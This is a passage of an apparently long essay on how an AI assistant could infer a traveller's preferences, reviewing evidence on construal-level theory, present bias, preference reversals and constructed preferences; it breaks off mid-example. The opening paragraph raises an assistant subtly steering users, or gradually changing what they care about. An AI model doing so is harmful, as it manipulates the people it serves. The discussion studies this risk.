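Steering is a worse problem for this view than for the others. If users form their preferences partly in the conversation, an assistant can steer them into a preference that they may sincerely endorse. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell real help from subtle manipulation as an open question. The assistant could partly check for steering by asking again later with the options in a different order, or by telling the user how it put the question and seeing whether they still stand by their answer. Neither check would catch an assistant that had gradually changed what the user cares about.

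### When asking is too costly or too late

Questions take time and attention. If an hour is worth €10 to the user, a 15-minute interview like the one for the moral graph takes €2.50 worth of their time. That is reasonable before a year of train journeys, but absurd before a 24-cent carbon offset on a grocery delivery. An assistant therefore has to consider the stakes, even though Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices*, a commentary that draws on Chang, argues that whether to delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice and not on the stakes. Chang's own examples of hard choices include cereal or a doughnut, which few people want to discuss with an assistant every morning.

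Some users also delegate a task because they don't want to think about it. Keswani and colleagues asked 150 Americans whether they would prefer an AI system that reasons like a thoughtful person if the alternatives were equally accurate. Most preferred it for moral dilemmas and bail decisions, but scheduling meetings was among the tasks where people were least likely to have a preference. Booking a train is probably closer to scheduling a meeting. Chang says it would be "a shame" to drift through hard choices, but she doesn't call it irrational, and a user may prefer to save their commitments for something more important than a train trip.

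Sometimes the assistant can't ask. If a fare expires at 2 a.m. while the user is asleep, waiting for an answer means letting it expire, which may be expensive. If earlier conversations produced a rule that covers the trip, such as "take the train unless someone is waiting for me", the assistant can check the calendar and book. If the trip raises something new, such as a night train with only shared cabins left, the assistant has to guess from what the user has said and chosen before. In the morning, it can explain the main reason for its choice so that the user can correct the rule before the next trip.

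## Does thinking abstractly change what people favour?

An assistant often has to guess what its user wants when, for example, they said in January that they wanted to fly less but booked a flight in June. It would help to know whether people's answers change predictably over the months in between. A popular idea in psychology is that people endorse goals from a distance, while the drawbacks are still vague, and feel them only up close. If that is right, the assistant could expect that in January the user gave too little weight to the five extra hours the trip takes by train, or that in June they gave those hours too much.

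The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed the best-known version of this idea, construal-level theory. Hundreds of experiments seemed to support it, but large recent replications have found that its central effect is tiny or absent. The evidence is better that people's choices shift as the moment approaches, though most of it is about food and all of it can be explained without the theory.

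### From distance to choice

Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, define psychological distance as how far something seems from the self in the here and now, whether in time, space, social relation or likelihood. Construal level is how abstractly a person represents an action or event. The theory's first claim is that greater distance raises construal level. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, illustrate this with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, you think of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, you think about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

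*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary that defends the theory, argues that this happens because abstract features change less over distance. You can know a year ahead that the wedding will celebrate the couple, but you may not know which hotel you will stay in.

Second, people who think abstractly give more weight to why they would do something (its desirability) and less to how they would do it (its feasibility). In an example from The Behavioral Scientist's *What is Construal level theory In Behavioral Science?*, a holiday months away seems relaxing, but by the day before people are wondering whether they packed sunscreen. Third, this changes what people choose, so that goals and values decide distant choices and practical constraints decide near ones.

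In the train example, the theory implies that a user thinks about lower emissions in January and about €80 and five hours in June, so they could switch from the train to the flight without learning anything new. But this prediction is not definite, because a user who thought abstractly about the June trip might also decide that family matters most and fly to have dinner with their mother. The theory also gives no reason to trust one way of thinking over the other.

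### The original studies and the meta-analysis

In 1998, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday activities either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, participants picked one of two descriptions from a questionnaire called the Behavior Identification Form. "Locking a door", for instance, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The first describes how and the second why, so researchers count the second as more abstract. People who imagined next year picked the abstract descriptions more often, by 0.92 standard deviations (d = 0.92). With an effect of that size, a random person from the "next year" group would pick more of them than a random person from the "tomorrow" group about 74% of the time.

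Fujita and colleagues found a similar effect of physical distance in 2006. They asked 68 students in New York to imagine living in a new apartment either 3 miles away or 3,000 miles away, near Los Angeles. The students who imagined the distant apartment chose more abstract descriptions (d = 0.55).

Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) combined 267 experiments from 106 papers in a meta-analysis, *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction*. They found medium-sized effects of psychological distance on abstraction and on its supposed consequences, such as people's judgements and intentions.

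A meta-analysis can be badly wrong if researchers mostly publish positive results. In an experiment with 32 participants split evenly between two groups, a difference has to reach about d = 0.72 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true effect is much smaller, an experiment of this size will reach significance only when chance exaggerates the effect, so averaging many such results gives an inflated estimate. Calderon and colleagues describe a 2024 preprint in which Maier and co-authors reanalysed the 2015 data with methods that correct for this bias. Their corrected estimate of the effect of distance on abstraction was near zero, and they found far more positive results in the literature than studies of that size should have produced.

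Alison Ledgerwood, who worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, came to doubt its estimate too. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood write that it was probably too high. They warn that correcting such estimates depends heavily on assumptions about which results went unpublished, so a new experiment with many participants is better evidence than another reanalysis.

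### The 2026 replication

Calderon and colleagues organised a much larger test, in which 78 laboratories randomly assigned 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions to one of four experiments, with nearly 3,000 people in each. Two experiments repeated the studies of time and space as closely as possible. The other two adapted the same design to social distance and likelihood, because the team found no suitable studies of these to repeat. All four used the Behavior Identification Form. A positive effect means that distance made people's descriptions more abstract.

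| Kind of distance | Close version | Distant version | Original effect (d) | Effect in 2026 (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow | Doing them next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A new home just outside your city | A new home near a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | A friend who has a 95% chance of moving needs help | The friend has a 5% chance of moving | None | 0.03 |
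| Social | Someone similar to you does the activities | Someone very different does them | None | −0.27 |

Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction and statistically distinguishable from zero, and then only barely (d = 0.08, 95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.16). People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.4 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.1 for people who imagined tomorrow. With an effect this small, a random person from the "next year" group would score higher than a random person from the "tomorrow" group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A study would need 4,927 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the median study in the earlier literature had 70.

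The wording of the form explains why the result for social distance seems to contradict the theory. "Showing friendliness" sounds better than "saying hello", and a separate group of raters confirmed that the abstract options were more positive in general. Participants picked the more positive descriptions more often for people who resembled them. Once Calderon and colleagues controlled for this, the effect of social distance fell to d = 0.006, while the effect of time rose slightly to 0.12.

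In an earlier test by some of the same researchers, people's answers on the form changed a great deal (d = 1.42) when they were told outright to think abstractly or concretely, which suggests the form is sensitive enough to detect abstraction. But it covers only one kind of abstraction, thinking about why something is done rather than how. The theory also covers other kinds, such as how broadly people categorise things, which the replication didn't test.

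### The defence of the theory

The commentary defending the theory attributes the replication's result to how Calderon and colleagues ran it. According to the commentary, many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the language they were tested in, some translations changed the meaning of the materials, and the distance instructions were confusing, weak or confounded with how positive the options were. It also reports a reanalysis of some of the replication's data and a new study, both of which showed an effect of time on abstraction.

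The complaint about inattention has some basis. In the time experiment, 21.5% of participants couldn't correctly answer a question about when they had been asked to imagine the activities. But excluding them left the effect at 0.08, with a confidence interval that now just included zero. Bad translations are a less convincing explanation. If they were the problem, laboratories working in English should have found larger effects, but Calderon and colleagues found no sign that results varied by country or language.

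It is harder to tell whether the instructions were too weak. People rated next year as much further away than tomorrow, which suggests the instructions were strong enough. But the people who gave these ratings hadn't taken part in the experiment, and the commentary objects that such checks didn't test the actual instructions.

Sánchez and colleagues' experiment suggests that more forceful instructions help. They asked students to enter the date one day or one year ahead, then spend a full minute imagining their life at that time. They had decided in advance to exclude anyone who got the date wrong. Among the remaining 485 students, those imagining next year chose an average of 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.6 for those imagining tomorrow (d = 0.28). But their list of earlier studies includes an unpublished 2009 study of 897 participants in which the effect of time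 was reversed (−0.18).

A small effect of time therefore seems plausible, at least when people imagine the future vividly, but one as large as the original does not. The theory's wider record is also poor. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports repeating 20 randomly chosen published studies of the theory, with 6,513 participants in total, and 19 failed to replicate. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, a second commentary on the 2026 results, argues that researchers should stop treating them as a verdict of success or failure and reconsider how theories are revised as evidence accumulates. That may be good advice for psychologists, but a developer deciding today whether to build the theory into an assistant has little reliable evidence for it.

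### Abstraction and choices

Calderon and colleagues tested only the theory's first step, whether distance leads to abstraction. They didn't measure whether distance or abstraction changes what people choose, and they say such effects were outside their scope. A user might still favour the train more in January than in June, for reasons unrelated to how abstractly they think.

The replication does make abstraction an unlikely explanation for any large shift. Suppose imagining next year makes people 0.08 standard deviations more abstract, and each standard deviation of abstraction moves their choices by $b$ standard deviations. The part of the shift that passes through abstraction is then

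$$0.08 \times b.$$

Even if abstraction completely determined choices ($b = 1$), that part would be only 0.08. The 2015 meta-analysis found medium-sized effects on judgements and behaviour, or about 0.5 by the usual convention. Either those effects are exaggerated too, or they arise in some other way, or the questionnaire doesn't measure the kind of abstraction that matters.

At least one of these later effects has been hard to reproduce. In 2008, Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported that people judge wrongdoing more harshly and good deeds more favourably when the acts are distant. Other researchers then found the opposite. Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, ran four larger studies to resolve the disagreement. They found no systematic effect of distance in time, but social distance had the effect that the original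 study reported.

An assistant could also prompt its user to think abstractly by asking "Why do you want to travel with lower emissions?" just before it shows the tickets. People can think more abstractly when told to, as their answers on the questionnaire show. But choosing "securing the house" over "putting a key in the lock" doesn't require giving anything up, so we can't infer from those answers whether someone would pay €80 more for a train. If more users bought train tickets after being asked, the assistant would have a way to influence them, but we still wouldn't know which ticket they really preferred.

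### Snacks for next week

The clearest evidence that choices shift with time comes from experiments in which people make the same choice at two different times. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack to receive a week later. The employees could choose an apple, a banana, or something less healthy, such as crisps or a Mars bar. When the researchers came back, they asked everyone to choose again and told them they could have any snack.

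Choosing a week ahead, 99 people picked fruit and 101 picked an unhealthy snack. When the week was up, about 70 of the 99 switched to an unhealthy snack, while about five of the 101 switched to fruit. Random slips would have produced similar rates of switching in both directions, so something other than chance made people favour the unhealthy snacks the second time.

Hunger explained only some of the switching. The researchers visited people either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and told them at which of these times their snack would arrive. Among people due to get it after lunch, 44% of those who chose while hungry picked an unhealthy snack, against 26% of those who had just eaten. Their hunger when choosing affected what they ordered for a day when they wouldn't be hungry. But of the 37 people who chose fruit after lunch, for delivery after lunch, 62% still switched. They had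 been about as full when they first chose, so they hadn't simply misjudged how they would feel.

Read and van Leeuwen explain the switch by present bias, the pull of immediate gratification. In a simple version of their model, the value of an option is

$$U = u_0 + \beta\,(u_1 + u_2 + \dots),$$

where $u_0$ is the benefit now, $u_1$, $u_2$ and so on are later benefits, and $\beta$ is less than 1 for someone with present bias. In their example, the healthy option gives 25 units of benefit at first and 200 later, the unhealthy one gives 100 and 100, and $\beta$ is 0.5. For immediate eating, the healthy option is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150. When both are a week away, everything is in the future, so they are worth 112.5 and 100 and the healthy option wins. Nothing in this calculation refers to abstraction.

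The same model shows why the timing of a travel booking matters. Suppose the carbon saved is worth €140 to a user, who feels that benefit only after the trip. The train costs them €80 and takes time they value at €50, and $\beta$ is 0.9.

- In January, every cost and benefit is in the future, so the train comes out ahead by 0.9 × (140 − 130) = €9.
- Two weeks before the trip, they pay the €80 now but spend the hours later. The train is still ahead, by 0.9 × (140 − 50) − 80 = €1.
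- On the morning of the trip, both costs are immediate, and the train loses by 130 − 0.9 × 140 = €4.

Present bias explains a flight booked on the day better than one booked weeks ahead, when the five hours are still nearly as distant as they were in January. In both cases, it explains the booking only if the user was close to indifferent or has a strong bias.

### Groceries and canteen lunches

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) later tested the same idea in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, using free grocery deliveries to 389 customers of two shops, one in Chicago and one in Los Angeles. Customers ordered from a list of 20 foods a week ahead, and at the door the delivery person surprised them with a chance to swap up to four items. Forty-six per cent swapped at least one, a much weaker shift than among the office workers who had planned to eat fruit. The final baskets had fewer fruits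 and vegetables and more calories than the orders. The team added Los Angeles as a full replication of the Chicago results and found the same pattern there.

Lunch orders shift a little too. *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?* describes three field studies of how far ahead people order. In the one that included orders for immediate eating, advance orders had about 100 fewer calories, or 10%. A second study forced a delay on some orders and found a drop of about 5%, which was only marginally significant. Some direct evidence also supports present bias as the explanation. In *Time Preferences and Food Choice*, a field experiment with grocery purchases, Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2023) found that a two-question measure of how much people focus on the present strongly predicted the food they chose.

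But the shift doesn't appear everywhere. Danzer and Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, followed 73 people at a college canteen in Bavaria who chose lunches both for the same day and for a week later. When choosing for the same day, people moved towards less healthy main dishes but healthier desserts, so their meals as a whole were as healthy as the ones they chose a week ahead. Someone looking only at the main dishes would have concluded that they had abandoned their plans. An assistant that looks only at flights could make the same mistake about a user who flies to a wedding and cancels another trip to make up for it.

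Danzer and Zeidler also asked their participants to divide money between earlier and later dates. Most did so consistently, and their consistency with money did not predict their consistency with food. This is a reason for caution about applying the food results to the train, because taking it means spending extra money and travel time, and neither is much like choosing a snack.

### A goal stated six months ago

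An assistant shouldn't discount a goal merely because its user stated it in January about a trip in June. Nor should it treat the January goal as the user's clear-headed view and the June booking as a loss of perspective. The effect of time on how abstractly people think is too small to justify either, and nobody has shown that it changes decisions like booking a trip.

Even if the user stated a goal only yesterday, the assistant doesn't know what they would give up for it unless they said so. It can expect some users to choose more pleasant or convenient options as the moment of choice approaches, particularly with food, but this only predicts what they will pick. The office workers who switched to chocolate could have given in to temptation, or they could have first ordered fruit to look sensible in front of a stranger.

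The assistant may learn more from the user's circumstances in January than from the date. Someone who swears off flying after a night on an airport floor may be like the employees who ordered next week's snack while hungry. The assistant could raise the subject again on an ordinary day in April and mention the €80 and the five hours. If the user chooses the train then but the flight on the morning they leave, they can't have switched because they didn't know how much money and time were involved. The assistant still shouldn't assume that the user wants to be held to the April answer. When Sadoff and colleagues later let customers give up the chance to make swaps, 60% of those who had kept to their first order accepted, compared with 44% of those who had changed it.

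## Are concrete choices stable enough to follow?

Defenders of following concrete choices treat a flight booking as good evidence of what the user wants, because the user could see the trade-offs when making it. That holds only if the user would have ranked the flight and the train the same way however the assistant had asked. Psychologists have tested whether rankings are stable in this way since around 1970, mostly with small bets. People often rank the same two options differently depending on whether they choose between them, price each one, or see only one at a time. Their rankings can differ within an hour, without any new information, so neither a change of mind nor a closer deadline explains the difference.

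### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

One bet gives a 28 in 36 chance of winning $10, and another gives a 3 in 36 chance of winning $100. On average the first pays $7.78 and the second $8.33. When researchers ask people to choose between the bets, most take the first, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, most want more for the second.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in 1971. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected it to vanish, or at least shrink greatly, under stronger incentives and stricter controls. It did neither, as Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) recount in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* Researchers have since reproduced it easily in many experiments but found it hard to eliminate.

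In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman published a study to find the cause. Their subjects chose the safer bet in 74% of cases but gave it the higher price in only 34%. In 45% of cases they chose the safer bet and priced the long shot higher, and in 4% they did the opposite. Paying subjects according to their answers made no systematic difference.

The cause may be that people's preferences are circular, or that one of the two questions distorts their answers. To tell these apart, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman added a third option, a fixed sum of cash. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $7 and the long shot at $12. The researchers then had them choose between each bet and $9.

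- If they take the long shot over $9, and $9 over the safer bet, both prices were accurate and their preferences really are circular.
- If they take $9 over the long shot, they overpriced the long shot by the standard of their own choices.
- If they take the safer bet over $9, they underpriced the safer bet.

Most reversals came from overpriced long shots. Circular preferences explained perhaps 5% to 10% of them.

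Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990), in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, attribute the overpricing to the form of the answer. A feature counts for more when it is on the same scale as the response. A price is in dollars, so the $100 prize gets more attention than the 3 in 36 chance of winning it. People may also start from $100 and not lower their price enough.

### The same choice eight times

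Despite these results, some concrete choices are stable. In Loomes and Pogrebna's own experiment, 184 people at the University of Warwick chose between an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50 eight times, among many other questions. Of these, 127 chose the safer bet every time and 17 chose the riskier one every time, so 144 never switched. That is far more consistent than the 25% switching rate that Sugden reported, probably because most participants clearly preferred one bet.

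Loomes and Pogrebna also measured how much participants valued each bet in two ways. In one, participants chose repeatedly between the bet and sums of money from £4 to £11, and the bet's value was the sum they would choose over the bet about half the time. In the other, they moved a slider to state the value directly. The researchers avoided any mention of buying, selling or prices, to make the slider task as much like choosing as they could.

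Values inferred from choices contradicted the direct choice between the bets for only 13 people, compared with 118 for values from the slider. All but one contradiction under each method were in the usual direction. Eighty-five people chose the safer bet all eight times but valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay. The long shot's average value was £18.32 on the slider and £6.55 when inferred from choices.

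The slider answers were consistent with each other, though. People who put a high value on one long shot also put a high value on another, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean that participants ranked in exactly the same order on both bets). The choice-based values were consistent too, but the correlation between the slider value and the choice-based value of the *same* long shot was only about 0.17. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which method shows the "true" preference.

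People make inconsistent choices when the options are close. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a 1951 experiment in which people repeatedly accepted or refused a gamble that had a one in three chance of losing 5 cents and otherwise paid a prize. One person always refused when the prize was 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For prizes between those amounts, their acceptance rate rose from 7% to 93%. Similarly, a user who turned down an €80 surcharge might have accepted it on another day.

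Wavering can even look like a circular preference. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people who like two bets equally but are less sure what the long shot is worth. Offered a certain sum instead, each has a 27% chance of preferring the long shot to the cash and a 7% chance of preferring the safer bet to it. The chance that one of them picks the long shot over the cash, the cash over the safer bet, and the safer bet over the long shot is

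$$0.27 \times 0.93 \times 0.5 \approx 0.126,$$

or about 13 people in 100. Only 2 or 3 would go round the circle the other way. A researcher would probably conclude that something systematic was wrong with these people's preferences, when all they had was ordinary uncertainty. An assistant that finds a user choosing train over coach, coach over flight and flight over train could make the same mistake.

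### When choosing favours the principle

Pricing inflates long shots, but choosing is biased too, so we can't simply trust choices and ignore prices. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and colleagues (1988) told people that about 600 people a year died on Israel's roads and described two safety programmes. One would cut deaths to 500 a year and cost $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 and cost $12 million. When asked to choose between them, 67% favoured the more expensive programme.

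Other participants did a matching task, in which they saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally good. For example, an answer below $55 million for the expensive programme's cost implies that $55 million is too much. Only 4% of the answers implied a preference for the expensive programme.

To explain this, Tversky and colleagues proposed that the weight people give each feature depends on the elicitation method. If $s$ is how good an option is on safety and $c$ is how good it is on cost, its value under method $m$ is

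$$V_m = \alpha_m s + \beta_m c,$$

and the more important feature, here safety, gets relatively more weight in choice than in matching:

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{choice}}}{\beta_{\text{choice}}} > \frac{\alpha_{\text{matching}}}{\beta_{\text{matching}}}.$$

Because of this prominence effect, the two methods give different trade-off prices for the same thing. The expensive programme saves 70 more lives for $43 million more, so someone who chooses it accepts a price of at least $614,000 a life. Someone who fills in $33 million as its cost is willing to pay only $21 million more than for the cheap programme, or $300,000 a life.

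The effect also appears outside these two tasks. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, a follow-up by Gregory Fischer and Scott Hawkins, found that people also favoured the option with more of the important feature when they judged how strongly they preferred one option to the other. They favoured it less when they rated the options, and less still when they valued them in money. This is probably because people can choose by going with whatever matters most, but to give a number they have to work out how much it matters.

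Selart, Boe and Gärling (1999), in *Reasoning About Outcome Probabilities and Values in Preference Reversals*, found a large difference between matching and rating in a small experiment on medical treatments. In matching, students gave a treatment's effectiveness 1.85 times as much weight as its pain relief. When they rated treatments one by one, the ratio was 4.25. The group had only 16 students, and the second ratio leaves out four of them, so the exact ratios mean little.

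The formula may be wrong even if the effect is real. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that judgements of bets didn't fit it, and argued that the method changes both the weights people give the information and how they combine it. But people in their experiments still ranked the bets differently when they rated them than when they named a buying price.

These findings complicate the contrast between an abstract commitment that ignores costs and a concrete choice that takes them into account. The people who chose the expensive safety programme could see both costs, and their choice still stayed close to the general principle that lives matter more than money. The matching task made them sensitive to cost. So a user who thinks the climate matters more than money might pick the train from a list and then, when the assistant asks how much extra they would pay for it, say €40. For a user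 who cares most about arriving on time, a straight choice would instead make the flight look more attractive than a careful trade-off would. An assistant therefore can't correct for prominence until it knows which feature the user thinks is most important.

### One option at a time

An assistant might offer its user a list of tickets, or it might find one and ask, "Shall I book this?" In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) showed that people's preferences can reverse depending on whether they see options together or separately, even when the question stays the same. He asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, about $27 against $19. Among students who saw only one, offers were higher for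 the dictionary that looked new, about $24 against $20. The difference between $24 and $20 could easily be chance on its own, but the reversal as a whole was highly significant.

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they do know that a torn cover is bad. When they see the dictionaries together, they can compare the number of entries, so they give it more weight.

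He tested this with two applicants for a programming job. One had written 70 programs in an obscure computer language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. The participants, students at the applicants' university, said they understood what the grades meant much better than what the number of programs meant. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) report in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* that participants who saw both applicants offered the experienced one $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. Those who saw only one offered the experienced applicant $26,800 or the one with better grades $32,700.

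A carbon figure is more like the number of programs than the grades, because most travellers know what €80 and five hours mean to them but not whether 0.2 tonnes of CO2 is a lot. If the assistant proposes a single flight and mentions its emissions, the figure will probably have little effect on the traveller's choice. Rodemeier's supermarket experiment fits this, since shoppers responded to the amount of carbon only when they had seen different amounts on different visits.

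The assistant could give the user something to compare the figure with, but its choice of comparison would influence the user's answer. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two business school applicants with test scores of 610 and 590. Both look good if the average is 500, but if it is 600, one looks good and the other bad. Similarly, 0.2 tonnes looks large beside the emissions of a train journey and small beside a person's annual emissions, though both comparisons are accurate.

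Showing options side by side is sometimes clearly better. In another study, Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only a set of 24 intact dinnerware pieces valued it more than other people valued a larger set, which had the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one, and that preference is hard to fault because they could throw the broken pieces away.

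But comparison can also mislead. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), a post on an economics blog, asks whether the dictionary with 20,000 entries is better. It is heavier, and finding a word in it takes longer. A shop could likewise advertise that a device displays 1.073 billion colours, compared with a rival's 16.7 million, and say less about the device's shorter battery life. An assistant that listed two trains' emissions to the nearest gram could make a trivial difference look like a reason to choose one over the other.

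### When prices are steadier than choices

More recent work suggests that choices are often less stable than stated prices. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* reports 22 studies comparing choices with the prices people say they would pay or accept. In one, 400 Americans considered two macarons or three macarons a week later. Among those asked to choose, 43% preferred three when the two were available immediately, and 88% did when the options were 51 and 52 weeks away. Among those asked how much they would pay for each option, the figures were 76% and 88%. The delay raised the share preferring three by 45 percentage points when people chose and by 12 when they stated prices.

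The proposed explanation is that naming a price makes people think of what similar things cost elsewhere. Three macarons cost more than two in any shop, whenever they arrive. This comparison should help only if the feature in question affects market prices. For example, a flat's size predicts its rent well, but its architectural style doesn't.

A user could therefore give a fairly steady price for a first-class seat. They are less likely to have a steady price for avoiding a tonne of carbon, because few travellers have ever knowingly paid for that. Even a steady price may not match a user's choices. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants valued long shots very consistently, but at sums that bore little relation to what they chose. Several attempts to reproduce well-known context effects have also failed, including attempts to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior third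 option makes a similar but better one more popular.

### Constructed preferences

Slovic and several of his co-authors concluded from reversals like these that people often don't have a ready-made preference for a question to uncover. They construct one while answering, and the question affects which considerations they use. Slovic and colleagues describe preferences as "constructed—not merely revealed". If they are right, it may be a mistake to ask which answer shows what a person wanted all along, because the person may not have had a definite preference before answering.

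People can construct an answer on the spot and still give the same one every time, as 144 of Loomes and Pogrebna's participants did. Most people know without working it out that they would rather pay €50 than €60 for the same seat. Construction matters most when people trade off goods they rarely compare, or when the options are nearly equal.

Experience can also make choices more stable. Owning something tends to raise the price people put on it, as it did with the coffee mugs, but a 2003 study by the economist John List found that this effect can shrink among people who regularly buy and sell. A user who travels by train every month has probably worked out how much they mind an extra hour on board. They may have had no such practice with carbon, because they can't learn from the journey whether saving 0.2 tonnes was worth €80.

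Past choices are a reasonable guide to what a user will choose from a similar list of trips, but a much weaker guide to what they would pay for the same benefit in other decisions. Suppose a user's bookings imply that they would pay between €250 and €650 to avoid a tonne of CO2, but they say €100 when asked. Neither figure has to be the result of a mistake or a lie. The assistant can use the bookings to pick the next train, but it would be rash to rely on them to spend €250 of the user's money on offsetting a tonne of CO2.

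This evidence doesn't make the abstract commitment more reliable. "I want to cut my travel emissions" is also an answer given on a particular occasion, and the prominence effect suggests that people lean towards what they consider important whenever they don't have to name a figure. The evidence also leaves Sugden's case for letting people choose intact, because he never assumed that their preferences were stable. It counts against an assistant that books without asking and says it is only doing what the user's choices have shown they want. If that assistant has seen the user choose only from lists that put price first and emissions behind a link, it has learned only what they pick from such lists.

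## Which side people take when shown the conflict

When a user's goal and their bookings favor different tickets, an assistant could show them the conflict and let them decide. Since the 1960s, researchers have shown people that their choices between bets broke basic rules of consistency. Those who had said beforehand that they wanted to follow a rule often changed their choices to fit it, though this depended a good deal on the rule. People who had never said they wanted the rule mostly kept breaking it. Researchers have much less evidence about goals like cutting emissions, where following the goal takes more money and time.

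### Arguments for and against a rule

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky published a well-known test based on a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In a draw with 100 numbered tickets, option A pays $1 million on every ticket. Option B pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the rest. Many people choose A. If both options are changed so that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, many of the same people switch to B, since neither option guarantees $1 million anymore.

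This breaks the independence rule, under which tickets that pay the same under either option shouldn't affect your choice. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A and B each time, and the payoffs on the other eleven tickets don't change between the first choice and the second. So someone who takes A the first time should take it the second time too.

Slovic and Tversky had people choose, gave them an argument for the opposite choice, and let them choose again. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports that most participants broke the rule and few changed their choices. In a second experiment, people read the arguments for both sides before choosing. They found the argument against the rule more compelling, yet most followed the rule in Allais's problem. So what people find persuasive may be a poor guide to what they will choose.

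The first experiment had only 29 subjects, and nobody won or lost any money. But Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, credit the economists Humphrey and Kruse with confirming its result by modern standards. Humphrey and Kruse paid 147 people according to their choices. Of the 60 who broke the rule at first, 32 followed it after reading the case for it. Of the 87 who followed it at first, 33 broke it after reading the case against it. Although many people changed their choices, the overall share who broke the rule stayed at about 41%. An assistant that gave users only one of the two arguments could probably have moved many of them toward that argument's conclusion.

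### Choosing the rule first

Slovic and Tversky's subjects had never said they wanted the rule. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State, which rules they wanted to govern their choices.

Subjects saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown bets with prizes of up to $30. They decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to make it themselves, and this decision could determine what they earned. Each of the six standard rules, including independence, had a deliberately silly opposite. Between 82% and 90% of subjects wanted each standard rule, but only 5% to 15% wanted each opposite, so they weren't simply agreeing to everything.

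Next, subjects chose between bets that had led people to break the rules in earlier studies. Wanting to follow a rule evidently didn't help people follow it. Those who had asked for a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

In the next stage, reconciliation, subjects saw their rule next to the choices that broke it, with an explanation of which options would have followed the rule. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

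| What subjects did | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule and kept their choices | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict standing | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

When subjects resolved a conflict with a standard rule, they sided with the rule almost four times out of five. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that the original choices were mistakes, because subjects knew more when they revised them. But in a fifth of the conflicts with a silly rule, subjects changed their choices to fit that rule too. Apparently some people will change their choices to fit any rule they are shown, as long as they selected it earlier.

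The conflicts that subjects left unresolved are harder to interpret. Tiredness may explain some of them, since in a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself instead of using the rule cost $1, subjects left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last. In other cases, subjects may have wanted the rule in general but an exception in that case, which is a coherent preference.

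One participant said the choices they changed were the ones they had found hardest to make. For people like this, the rule may work as a tie-breaker, as it could for a user who is struggling to choose between a train and a flight. But we can infer little from this about a user who clearly prefers to fly.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Transitivity, which rules out preferences that go in a circle, was one of the six. Herweg and colleagues give an example in which someone might have a reason to break it, even though it seems hard to object to. A computer draws a number from 1 to 100. The risky bet pays €24 on numbers up to 40 and €5 otherwise. The middle bet pays €14 on numbers up to 70 and €3 otherwise. The safe bet always pays €9.

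Suppose you hate discovering that you would have won more with the other bet.

- Between the risky and middle bets, you take the middle one, because on numbers 41 to 70 the risky bet would leave you with €5 when you could have had €14.
- Between the middle and safe bets, you take the safe one, because on numbers above 70 the middle bet would leave you with €3 when you could have had €9.
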